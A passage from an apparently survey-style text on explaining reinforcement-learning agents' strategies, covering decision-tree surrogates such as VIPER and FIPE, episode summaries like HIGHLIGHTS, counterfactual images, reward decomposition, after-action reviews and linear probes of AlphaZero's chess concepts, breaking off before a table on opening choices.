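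VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They performed perfectly on Pong (given coordinates instead of pixels), a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. A tree of that size can still be hard to read. A binary tree with 999 nodes has 500 leaves and so gives 500 rules, at least one of which has nine or more conditions.

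Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can verify them. In toy Pong, their verification tool found a starting state from which the tree would lose. After making the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses. The proof doesn't apply to the network that the tree imitates.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), the extracted tree performs poorly whenever a tree is a poor fit to the agent's policy. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to games with several learning agents.

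### Tactics from 43 board games

Board games are harder because an agent may have hundreds of legal moves, and a tree with a separate output for each would be unreadable. In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) avoid this by using a tree that rates one possible move at a time. They used Ludii, a system that runs many different board games, and aimed to find basic tactics that could go into a beginner's manual.

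Their agents are simpler than AlphaZero. Each has a list of local patterns, such as "this move completes or breaks a line of five black pieces", and a weight for each pattern. A move's score is the sum of the weights of the patterns it matches, and the agent converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. Training starts with single-condition patterns and combines them into larger ones during self-play, while adjusting the weights to imitate a tree search. By the end, an agent has up to 400 patterns from training, plus the 72 to 452 simple ones it started with.

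Tactics are hard to read from the largest weights because many patterns overlap, and Soemers and colleagues distinguish three causes. Some patterns overlap by definition, because a move that matches a compound pattern must also match its parts. Others overlap because of a game's rules. In chess, for example, a pawn moves diagonally only when it captures, so "pawn moves diagonally" and "pawn captures diagonally" match the same moves (ignoring the rare en passant rule). Overlap can also come from how the agents play. Search-based agents nearly always open Tic-Tac-Toe in the centre, so some patterns that occur together in self-play would occur separately against an opponent who opened in a corner.

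When two patterns always match together, only the sum of their weights affects play. Suppose both pawn patterns have a weight of 1. The agent would play identically if the weights were 3 and −1, but a reader who saw only the −1 would conclude that the agent avoids captures.

A decision tree reduces this problem because it chooses one pattern at a time. At each branch, the fitting algorithm picks the pattern that best separates moves the agent rates highly from moves it rates poorly. Once it has used one of the pawn patterns, the other separates nothing further, so the algorithm doesn't pick it. Soemers and colleagues suspect that people would prefer the pattern that shows the captured piece, but the algorithm doesn't take this into account when choosing between the two.

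The trees differ in what they output. The most exact ones predict the agent's raw score for a move, which means little to a person. Others place the move in the top quarter, middle half or bottom quarter of the legal moves, or estimate how close it is to being the best. The simplest to read are chains of "if this pattern matches, stop here; otherwise try the next one". Trees with more readable output generally played worse, though the order varied between games. The trees that predict raw scores played nearly as well as the full agents, even when limited to five levels, and so to at most 31 patterns.

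Soemers and colleagues also used the trees to guide a search that had one second per move, and played it against the same kind of search without guidance. The table gives the average win rate across 30 of the larger games.

| Levels in the tree | Most patterns it can use | Wins, raw-score trees | Wins, three-class trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64% | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 68% | 66% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 67% |
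| 4 | 15 | 69% | 68% |
| 5 | 31 | 66% | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 59% | 56% |

With all of the agent's patterns, the search won only 58% on average. Checking hundreds of patterns takes time away from looking ahead, which is probably why small trees did better. The full set's median was 69%, so it worked well in a typical game and very badly in a few. Because much of the playing strength comes from the search, these figures don't show how much of the agent's skill a tree has captured. Soemers and colleagues tested playing strength and did not report how often a tree's top move matched the agent's.

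They then inspected trees for two games. In Tic-Tac-Toe, one tree with a single pattern recommends blocking a line of two opposing pieces, and another in effect recommends the centre. Both strategies are sensible and already familiar to children who play the game. The first tree's pattern also requires a certain neighbouring cell to be off the board, which is redundant because it is always true when the rest of the pattern matches.

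The results were more mixed for Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. One tree gives a move a 22% chance of being the best if it helps to cut a potential link between two opposing pieces, and 1% otherwise. This closely resembles bridge intrusion, a well-known tactic. A second tree slightly discourages moves along the opponent's edges, but it rates nearly every move as average whether or not the move matches this pattern, so a player would gain little from it. A third strongly discourages any move in the second ring of cells from the edge. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this, and suspect it is an artefact of the weak search that the agent learned from. If they are right, the tree may accurately describe an unsound strategy.

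### Strategies that unfold over time

Decision trees describe what an agent does at a single moment, so they cannot easily express a sequence such as "capture the starport first, then use its aircraft". Sequeira and colleagues wrote their temporal-logic formulas for StarCraft II to describe such sequences. In their scenarios, the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. It can first capture one of two smaller targets to gain reinforcements. One possible target, a starport, provides aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

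The researchers recorded 1,000 battles by each of three agents. One was trained by reinforcement learning, one acted at random, and one followed six rules that the researchers had written. Software recorded 51 kinds of fact for every time step, such as whether the agent had aircraft or was advancing on the command centre. The search for formulas filled in two templates, one linking a condition to the action that follows it and the other linking an action to the goal it leads to.

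For one group of battles by the rule-following agent, the search found this formula (with the names of the facts written out):

F(aircraft present AND X(G[0,60](aircraft target the command centre))).

X means "at the next step", and G[0,60] means "at every step from now until 60 steps later". The formula is true if, at some point, the agent has aircraft and, from the next step, they target the command centre for 60 steps without a break. It was true of every battle in the group and of almost none of the random agent's battles. It also matches one of the six hand-written rules, under which the agent attacks the command centre with aircraft alone once it has them.

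Matching known rules is a good test because the researchers could check the answer. But they had chosen some of the 51 facts with those rules in mind, so the search already had the terms it needed to express them. No one can be sure of that with an agent that learned for itself. The trained agent received a map of the battlefield, and its policy may depend on something that none of the 51 facts describes. Sequeira and colleagues noticed that its units often wandered around the middle of the map. They took this for indecision because they thought the search would otherwise have found a formula for it, but the search would also have found no formula if the units had a purpose that the 51 facts couldn't express.

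The template is also weaker than it may appear, because F requires only that the sequence happen at least once in a battle. An agent that gained aircraft three times and used them properly only once would satisfy the formula, even though it does not attack whenever it has aircraft.

The search ranks formulas by how well they distinguish the trained agent from the random one, because some things happen in most battles whatever the agent's strategy. The random agent's units also came close to the command centre in half of its battles. But this ranking can favour formulas that are usually false. In one group of the trained agent's battles, a top formula has the aircraft attacking at least 90% of the time over 100 steps. This was true in only 39% of the battles, but the formula scored 8.22 because it was almost never true of the random agent. A formula that was true in 90% of the trained agent's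 battles and 50% of the random agent's would score about 0.37. The chosen formulas therefore describe what distinguishes an agent from the random one, which may differ from what it usually does.

### Agreement, score and size

Researchers judge surrogates by how often they choose the same action as the agent, how well they play, and how large they are. A surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another, although a good result on one is often taken as evidence for the others. VIPER's trees had perfect scores but hundreds of rules, and Bastani's imitator with the higher agreement received no reward.

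Agreement can also be misleadingly high when one action is very common. If an agent waits in 95% of states and attacks in the rest, a surrogate that always waits agrees with it in 95% of states, even though the surrogate never attacks.

Even a real agreement of 95% may be too low to describe a long sequence of actions. If a surrogate matches the agent with probability p at each step, and errors are independent, it matches at all n steps with probability pⁿ. With 95% agreement per step, the surrogate matches the agent throughout a 50-step run about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). With 99%, it does so about 61% of the time. To match throughout half of the runs, it needs about 98.6% agreement per step.

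In practice, errors are rarely independent. If they all fall in one run in ten, and the surrogate is wrong half the time in those runs, the average agreement is still 95%, but the other nine runs match throughout. One error can also make others more likely, because a move that differs from the agent's may take the surrogate into states for which it had little training. Researchers therefore need to report where the disagreements occur as well as the average agreement.

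In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticize methods such as VIPER for optimizing reward rather than agreement with the agent. When the extracted decision tree chooses a different action from the agent, they argue, the rule behind its choice explains nothing about the agent's. They overstate the case a little, since every disagreement adds to the error that VIPER is designed to reduce. But disagreements that lower reward only slightly add little to that error, so a small tree will tend to leave them uncorrected.

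Their alternative, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward when it evaluates a surrogate:

η (π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))².

Here π is the probability the agent gives to an action, π̃ is the probability the surrogate gives to it, and η sets the weight of agreement relative to reward. If the agent gives an action 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.4, the penalty is 0.25η. FIPE also keeps a pool of up to ten surrogates, retests them after each round and drops the worst.

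Liu and colleagues tested the methods on small StarCraft II battles, with three or eight soldiers on each side. Besides trees, they used FIPE to train nearest-neighbour models, which copy the agent's action in the most similar recorded states, and support vector machines, which draw boundaries between states where the agent takes different actions.

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 v 3 | Wins, 3 v 3 | Agreement, 8 v 8 | Wins, 8 v 8 |
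|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Results from the smaller battles support the complaint. VIPER's tree won about as often as DAgger's but agreed with the agent less, differing on a third of its choices. FIPE's tree did better on both measures, so its closer agreement did not come with fewer wins. It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the penalty, because FIPE also selects its surrogates differently. At 89.3% agreement, if errors were independent, a tree would match the agent at every step in only about one in 300 runs of 50 steps.

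In the larger battles, agreement hardly varied between models, but the share of wins ranged from almost none to nearly four in five. The support vector machine agreed with the agent only 0.4 percentage points more often than VIPER's tree did, but won more than 100 times as often. These battles were decided either in a small share of the states or in states that the agreement figure did not cover. Liu and colleagues' formula averages agreement over the states that the agent reaches, and a surrogate that has gone wrong is usually in other states. The two models that won most of these battles are also difficult to read as a strategy, since neither produces a short list of rules.

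### A surrogate that plays well but differently

If a tree wins as often as the agent but chooses a different move in a third of the states, it describes the agent wrongly in those states. The errors matter more when the tree's moves lose more expected return, which the agent's Q-values can estimate. If the two moves have equal Q-values, the tree and the agent may be following the same strategy and breaking ties differently. If the tree's move has a much lower Q-value and the tree still wins, either the Q-values are inaccurate or the tree has a different strategy that also works.

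The second possibility could be good news for a player, or for an engineer who plans to run the tree in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. Both would use the tree itself, which people can test or verify directly. But nobody can conclude that the agent discovered the tree's strategy. For a safety researcher who wants to know what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation, the tree is a failed explanation, however well it plays.

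Alicioglu and Sun object to surrogates on these grounds, writing that imitation with decision trees does not explain the actual policy. They instead look for repeated patterns in the agent's own play. At each step of Pong, they record the position of the ball, the position of the agent's paddle, the action and the reward as a five-letter word, and then count the words. One of their two agents won its games 21–8 and 21–10, scoring 38 of its 42 points when the ball arrived by one route while its paddle stayed in the same region of the screen. They call this a learned winning strategy of playing in "defensive mode".

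That account may still be unfaithful, even though it avoids a surrogate. It rests on two games, and the agent may be repeating a fixed routine, as Greydanus and colleagues concluded about their own Pong agent. The five-letter words also omit the position of the opponent's paddle, which Alicioglu and Sun had recorded. If their agent relied on that paddle, as the Pong agents studied by Delfosse and colleagues apparently did, the method could not have shown it. Soemers and colleagues had an advantage here because their trees use the same patterns their agent uses to choose moves.

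### Policies that are readable from the start

Researchers can avoid the gap between an agent and its surrogate by making the agent itself readable. Some methods build a decision tree during reinforcement learning. Others produce a programmatic policy, a short program whose conditions and arithmetic determine each action.

Good programs and trees are hard to find. A neural network is trained through many small adjustments to its weights, but a small change to a program can change its behaviour completely or have no effect. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* notes that methods which learn a tree directly have needed special forms of policy or value function, and so could not use neural networks. One solution is to train a network first and then search for a program that imitates it, which again raises the problem of whether the two agree. Reviewing an early example in 2018, Bastani and colleagues noted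 that neural networks outperformed its programs even on cart-pole.

Readable policies have since become a large part of the field, as the counts in Saulières's 2026 survey show. A method called AI-Interpret, for example, turns policies into flowcharts that researchers have taught to people. But a policy that is readable in principle can still be too long to follow. Even if reinforcement learning had produced one of VIPER's larger trees directly, so that every rule in it was true of the agent, a reader would still have hundreds of rules to get through.

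## Showing selected episodes, counterfactuals and reward breakdowns

Most people couldn't learn a strategy by reading 500 rules, but they may be able to work it out by watching the agent play. Full recordings are long and mostly uneventful, so researchers can pick out a few episodes to show. They can also alter a frame to show when the agent would act differently, or break down the reward the agent expects from each action. The viewer then has to put the strategy into words, and may get it wrong even if everything on the screen is accurate.

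### Picking the episodes

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm of that name, which makes a short video of the moments when a wrong action would cost the agent most. It gives each state an importance of

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the agent's values for its best and worst actions. VIPER weights its training examples by the same gap, provided the agent takes the action it values most. While the agent plays, HIGHLIGHTS keeps a fixed number of states, and each new state that is important enough replaces the least important one. It saves the steps before and after each state for context. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps, drawn from 50 games.

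In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pill turns the ghosts blue so the player can eat them. The table gives invented values for an agent in four situations.

| Situation | Share of steps | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost in the next cell, two ways out | 2% | 40 | 39 | 2 | 38 | 1 |
| Blue ghost nearby | 5% | 60 | 45 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
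| Junction, no ghosts near | 13% | 50 | 44 | 43 | 7 | 6 |
| Corridor of pellets | 80% | 50 | 49 | 48 | 2 | 1 |

With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS shows the agent escaping from a ghost and chasing a blue one, situations that make up 7% of its play. The summary leaves out what the agent does at junctions, where it may always turn to clear the edge of the maze first. Each turn gains only a few points, so HIGHLIGHTS ranks none of them highly, yet together they could be the agent's most consistent strategy. A viewer who sees the agent go up in the escape clip may also think that going up was crucial, when the other way out was almost as good.

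Another problem is that HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-value estimates. If the agent has not learned that a dead end is dangerous, its Q-values for the actions there are nearly equal, so HIGHLIGHTS does not select the dead end, even though a safety researcher would particularly want to see it.

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) had to change the formula for the Atari version of Ms Pac-Man. This version has nine actions, some of them nearly interchangeable, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that hardly ever tries an action may give it an arbitrarily low value, so the gap between the best and worst actions means little. The paper instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. In the table above, this change selects the junction clip instead of the escape clip, and the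 same agent now appears to be a hunter with a preferred route.

A large gap doesn't guarantee an informative clip either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a method that shows what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. When the researchers chose states by their Q-values, the agents returned to their original path right after the different action, and the two versions looked almost identical.

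Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for strategic states, which serve as intermediate goals, without using the action values. If the agent's policy leads from one state to the next with probability p, they define the distance between them as −log p. Two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to a distance of −log 0.72, so the shortest route between two states is also the most probable. The method groups states that the agent readily moves between. Within each group, it picks states that lie on many of the routes to other groups and are far apart from each other.

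In a grid of four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the strategic states are the doors. Any agent has to use the doors, so only its choice between them reveals its own strategy. In games with too many states to map, the method covers only those within a fixed number of moves, which gives a local plan. Luss and colleagues tested their explanations by asking people to predict the agent's behaviour, and report that people understood the policy better.

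### What viewers learn from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on 40 people and then on another 48, who had to pick the better of two Ms Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. People chose correctly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random ones. But a viewer can tell which agent plays better without knowing either agent's strategy.

Huber and colleagues asked people directly about agents' strategies. They trained one agent on the normal score, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They recruited 134 people online and showed each person either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that avoids choosing similar scenes. Half the groups also saw saliency maps laid over the clips. Participants described each agent's strategy in writing and selected up to three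 objects that mattered most to it. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play for them.

| Clips | Score for objects | Correct comparisons, out of 3 | Satisfaction in the strategy task, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 1.6 | 3.17 |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 2.0 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 2.1 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with maps | 2.55 | 2.1 | 3.52 |

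The choice of clips clearly affected the object scores, but the maps did not improve them. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (2.13 against 1.50), but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people in the pilot studies misread the maps, taking attention spread over many parts of the screen as a sign of a good agent when the agent had not yet learned what was important.

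Most participants identified the agents' strategies only in part. A later paper by Huber puts their score at 37% of the maximum. Yet when they rated their satisfaction, including whether the videos had given them an idea of the agents' strategies, the average was above the midpoint of the scale.

The scoring also requires fairly little knowledge of an agent's strategy. Two of the researchers who trained the agents decided the correct answers in advance. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for choosing the power pill or Pac-Man and lost one for any other object. This tests whether people recognised the agent's goal and the information it relied on, but not whether they knew how it reached the pills or what it did when ghosts blocked the way. The answer key also assumes that each agent learned the goal its reward was meant to teach, which Langosco and colleagues showed can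 be false.

HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard for comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study of written policy summaries.

### How viewers generalise from examples

A clip shows what the agent did in one situation, and the viewer has to guess what it would do in others. Some researchers therefore choose examples from which a viewer could reconstruct the whole policy, but this requires an assumption about how people generalise. Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note in *Toward robust policy summarization* that earlier work assumed people infer the agent's goal and predict whatever actions serve it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. People might instead expect the agent to repeat its action from the most similar example they have seen.

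In the corridor from the first section, suppose the goal can be in any cell, and a summary shows the agent in cell 4 twice, stepping right when the goal is in cell 7 and left when the goal is in cell 1. Viewers then predict what the agent will do in cell 6 when the goal is in cell 5. Someone who has inferred that the agent moves toward the goal correctly predicts a step left. Someone who copies the closest example wrongly predicts a step right, because the closest example is the one with the goal in cell 7, where the agent and the goal are each two cells from their new positions. That viewer needed examples with the goal just to the left and just to the right of the agent.

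In 2019, Lage and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's actions after seeing summaries of this kind. Huber and colleagues report that predictions improved when the method of choosing examples matched the way people generalised, but people may generalise differently in different contexts. The same summary of genuine clips can therefore help one viewer predict the agent's actions and mislead another.

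Huber and colleagues chose HIGHLIGHTS to select clips partly because it makes no assumptions about how people reason. This avoids building in a wrong assumption, but it also means the clips aren't chosen to suit how viewers will generalise from them. A simulatability test, in which viewers predict the agent's actions, would show whether they generalise correctly if it used situations unlike the clips.

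### Striking episodes and common behaviour

Summaries also give a poor idea of how often an agent does something. In the study by Huber and colleagues, each summary showed five states with the ten steps before and after each, which was about 1% of a 10,000-step recording. If the agent performed a dramatic manoeuvre only five times in the recording, HIGHLIGHTS could fill the summary with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would remove most of the repeats, but would give a manoeuvre that happened once as much space as one that happened a thousand times.

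Random clips reflect how often situations arise, but they led to lower scores, probably because little happens in most of them. Researchers could keep the striking clips and state beside each one how often the situation arises and how often the agent responds to it in the same way. A clip of the agent turning back to hunt a blue ghost doesn't show whether it usually does so. If it hunts on nine of every ten opportunities, hunting is part of its strategy, even if the opportunities are rare, but if it hunts on only one in ten, the clip shows an exception.

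Viewers may not know which behaviour a clip is meant to illustrate. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents another way of choosing highlights, reports this problem and describes it as especially serious when an agent's behaviour changes quickly.

### Altering a frame until the agent acts differently

When a Pac-Man agent takes a long route to a pill, viewers cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the shorter route. A counterfactual image shows a similar frame in which the agent would have acted differently. If that frame has no ghost and the agent takes the short route, it was probably avoiding the ghost in the original frame.

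Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, produce such images with a technique developed for translating pictures, for example from horses into zebras. They record the agent's play and sort the frames by the action it chose. A generator network then learns to turn a frame from one action's group into a frame that could belong to another's. During training, the generator has to satisfy three requirements. The altered frame has to look like a real frame from the game. A classifier, which has learned to predict the agent's action from a frame, has to assign the altered frame to the new action. And translating the frame back should restore the original, so the generator has to keep this quantity small:

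‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖.

Here s is the original frame, a is the action the agent chose, and G(s, a′) is the frame altered towards the new action a′. The last requirement discourages the generator from changing things that don't affect the action.

The generator learns to make frames that the classifier matches to the intended action, but the agent may react differently. Huber and colleagues checked this by giving the altered frames to the agents. The three Pac-Man agents took the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, and two Space Invaders agents did so in 53% and 70%. With an earlier method by Olson and colleagues, the rate was only 17% to 28%. An image that doesn't lead the agent to take the intended action is a false explanation, but researchers can run the agent on each image and discard the ones that fail.

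The check is slightly artificial. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which let them detect movement. The researchers instead repeated the altered frame four times, so nothing on the screen appeared to move. An agent may react to the lack of movement as well as to the alteration.

Even when an altered image changes the agent's action, a viewer may not be able to tell which part of the alteration was responsible. For the agent that avoided ghosts, the generator changed more than half of the pixel values, though by an average of only 0.5% of the full brightness range. If a ghost disappears and some pellets also change, the image doesn't show which change mattered. Changing one object at a time in the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, would separate their effects.

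Huber and colleagues ran a preregistered study, with 81 participants after exclusions, to test whether the images help people. Everyone saw five states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen for each of three Pac-Man agents. One group saw only these states, a second also saw images made by Olson's method, and a third also saw images made by the new method. For each agent, participants scored a point if they picked the one object (besides Pac-Man) that its strategy centred on, such as the power pills.

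The average scores were 0.80 out of 3 without images, 1.18 with Olson's images and 1.65 with the new ones. The new images helped people identify the strategies, although the people who saw them still missed the right object nearly half the time. This group was no better than the others at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. Many people assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

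Participants' satisfaction in this study did not match how well they understood the agents. The group without images had the lowest scores but was significantly more satisfied than the group with Olson's images (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5). The group that saw the new images understood the agents best but was no more satisfied than either of the other groups. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

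The exclusions may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and dropped seven from the group with the new images, but none from the group without images. One reason for exclusion was never having looked at the altered frames, which could only apply to the groups that had them. The people who remained in those groups may therefore have been more attentive on average.

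### Splitting the expected reward

Many agents receive several kinds of reward, which training adds together. Reward decomposition keeps them separate, so that the value of an action is a sum of parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part is how much of one kind of reward the agent expects if it takes action a and then follows its usual policy. All the parts must be computed for the same policy. If one part were computed as if the agent would then seek only safety, and another as if it would seek only points, the total could be more than any single policy can earn.

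For example, a simulated fighter aircraft might have to choose between turning towards its opponent and flying away. The values here are invented.

| Reward for | Turn in | Fly away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a firing position | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Staying out of the opponent's line of fire | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Keeping a safe height | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The totals show only that the agent slightly prefers to turn in, while the breakdown shows that it accepts more danger for a better chance to shoot. If it makes the same trade in many situations, that preference is part of its strategy.

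Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*, apply reward decomposition to agents trained in simulated dogfights. They examine an agent's decisions across tactical situations to find its preferences and patterns of behaviour. They report that the method identifies the strengths and weaknesses of the agent's tactics, which they consider essential for debugging.

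But a breakdown contains the agent's forecasts, which can be wrong. If the agent expects to lose 4 points through danger but is usually shot down, the table above accurately describes a bad judgement. An engineer has to compare the forecasts with what happens in the simulator to find such errors. Even a forecast that is accurate in the simulator doesn't show that the tactic would work against real aircraft.

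A reward breakdown can use only the categories that the designers put into the reward. It might show that the agent values a firing position, but it would not show any new method the agent had found for reaching one. AlphaZero learned only from the result of the game, so its reward has no parts to separate. Huber and colleagues also note that the agent and its reward have to be designed for decomposition, whereas their counterfactual images work with agents that are already trained.

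User studies suggest that people find these breakdowns useful. The 2020 paper by Huber and colleagues describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which reward decomposition significantly improved people's understanding of an agent, while saliency maps had only a marginal effect. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined breakdowns with HIGHLIGHTS clips. Its participants who saw breakdowns reached 60% of the maximum score for understanding the agents, according to the GANterfactual-RL paper. The score of 1.65 out of 3 for counterfactual images is 55%, but the two figures come from separate studies, so the small difference is weak evidence about which method is better. Breakdowns also have an advantage when the agents differ in their rewards, because a chart labelled "power pills" nearly tells participants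 the answer.

### Reviewing an agent round by round

The US Army devised the After-Action Review in the 1970s so that soldiers could discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and what to improve. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for a person assessing an agent. The person predicts what will happen in the next few rounds of a game, watches those rounds and suggests reasons for the outcome before seeing an explanation from the agent.

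The agent played a custom StarCraft II game in which each side buys troops for two lanes and tries to destroy an enemy base, called a nexus. It searched ahead through possible moves and used a neural network to evaluate the positions it reached. The explanation was a diagram of part of this search.

In the first study, 11 students used the procedure, and many said it organised their thinking. But several seemed certain about the agent's long-term plan. One said, "I feel certain that the friendly's trying to destroy the bottom nexus". They had no good grounds for certainty, because the agent looked only two states ahead and the diagram couldn't have shown such a plan. The agent may still have favoured the bottom lane consistently, since the network's estimates of a position's value take the eventual result into account.

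A second study, with 22 people, compared the full diagram with a reduced version that showed only the possible actions and their values. People with the full diagram made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, and the other group made 20. They could also check the agent's forecasts against the next round, and some found errors. Others asked why the agent had not spent all its money, although only the participants, and not the agent, treated "spending everything" as a category of action.

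Neither study measured how accurately people described the agent's strategy. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment with 65 people who knew this kind of game but had no training in AI. All saw the same explanations, and 33 also followed the review procedure. Participants had to find ten errors in the agent's reasoning, such as a forecast of two troops from a building that can produce only one. The researchers took these errors from the agent's real behaviour and exaggerated some that were hard to notice.

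The procedure clearly helped, but people who followed it still found only 23% of the errors, compared with 8% in the other group. Khanna and colleagues say they were about six times as likely to find each error, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share they found was about three times as high. People who followed the procedure also reported twice as many problems, and 18% of their reports were correct, compared with 12% in the other group. Someone could also do well on this test without knowing the agent's strategy, because recognising an impossible forecast requires only knowing the rules of the game.

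## Finding concepts and plans inside the network

The explanations so far mostly compare the inputs and outputs of the agent's network, or replace the network with something simpler. Between input and output, a neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the activations for a chess position include an estimate of king safety, or a move the agent will play two turns later, a researcher may be able to find it. That would bring the explanation closer to how the agent decides, provided the agent uses that information.

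### Reading a concept with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a human concept from the activations of one layer. The researcher picks a concept that a program can calculate for any position, runs many positions through the network and fits the formula to the results. With z for the activations, the estimate is

g(z) = w·z + b.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and their values for some position are 4, 0 and 3. A probe with weights w of 0.5, 0 and −0.2 and a b of 0.1 estimates king safety at 2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5. The weights define a direction in activation space, called a concept vector. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player is in check, the probe converts the weighted sum plus b into a probability.

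McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted thousands of such probes. Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so a probe with a weight for every one could fit its training data partly by chance. They therefore chose w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. The first part is the average squared error. The second part penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations.

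They scored the probes on 30,000 positions that were not used for fitting. For numerical concepts, the score is r², which is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and coin-flipping gives 0.

A good score could still mislead, because the board contains everything needed to calculate king safety, and a sufficiently complicated probe could do the whole calculation without help from the network. This is one reason to keep probes simple. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes directly to the network's input. If a simple probe predicts king safety better from layer 10 than from the board, the network has done part of the calculation. As a second check, they tried to predict random numbers with probes, which should fail.

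### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The positions came from 100,000 recorded games in the ChessBase archive. Most of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, which scores features such as mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They applied the probes to copies of AlphaZero's network saved at different points during a million training steps.

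Many concepts became easier to read from the network at around 32,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on layer 10 could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Probes also became more accurate in later layers at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. Probes did poorly on some concepts, many of them about pawns. A second training run gave similar results.

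Some of the probe's errors were also informative. Among the positions where its estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, 12 estimates were too favourable to White, and in all 12 positions White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges of pieces before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network has to account for the captures, and the probe's estimates apparently reflected this.

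McGrath and colleagues also used a formula based on concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. Material (the worth of the pieces on the board) became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. After about 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces approached the ones that beginners learn. The formula is a surrogate for the value function, so it doesn't show that the network calculates its estimate from those concepts.

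Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, reached a similar chronology by studying samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material, while the one at 64,000 was better than the one at 32,000 at king safety in unbalanced positions. He thought the version at 128,000 steps could tell more reliably which attacks would succeed. One expert's impressions are limited evidence, but these are based on the agent's play and do not depend on probes.

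Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers had the versions play 1,000 games from each set. The version at 64,000 steps outperformed the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. For the next pair, the gaps were 152 and 123. Both times the gap was larger in the sharp openings, as Kramnik expected, but only slightly, and the paper calls this circumstantial evidence.

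AlphaZero's opening choices varied between training runs. The Ruy Lopez is an opening in which White brings out a knight and a bishop early. Black usually replies with a6, a pawn move, or the Berlin defence, a knight move. The table shows the probability that each of four separately trained networks gave to these replies.

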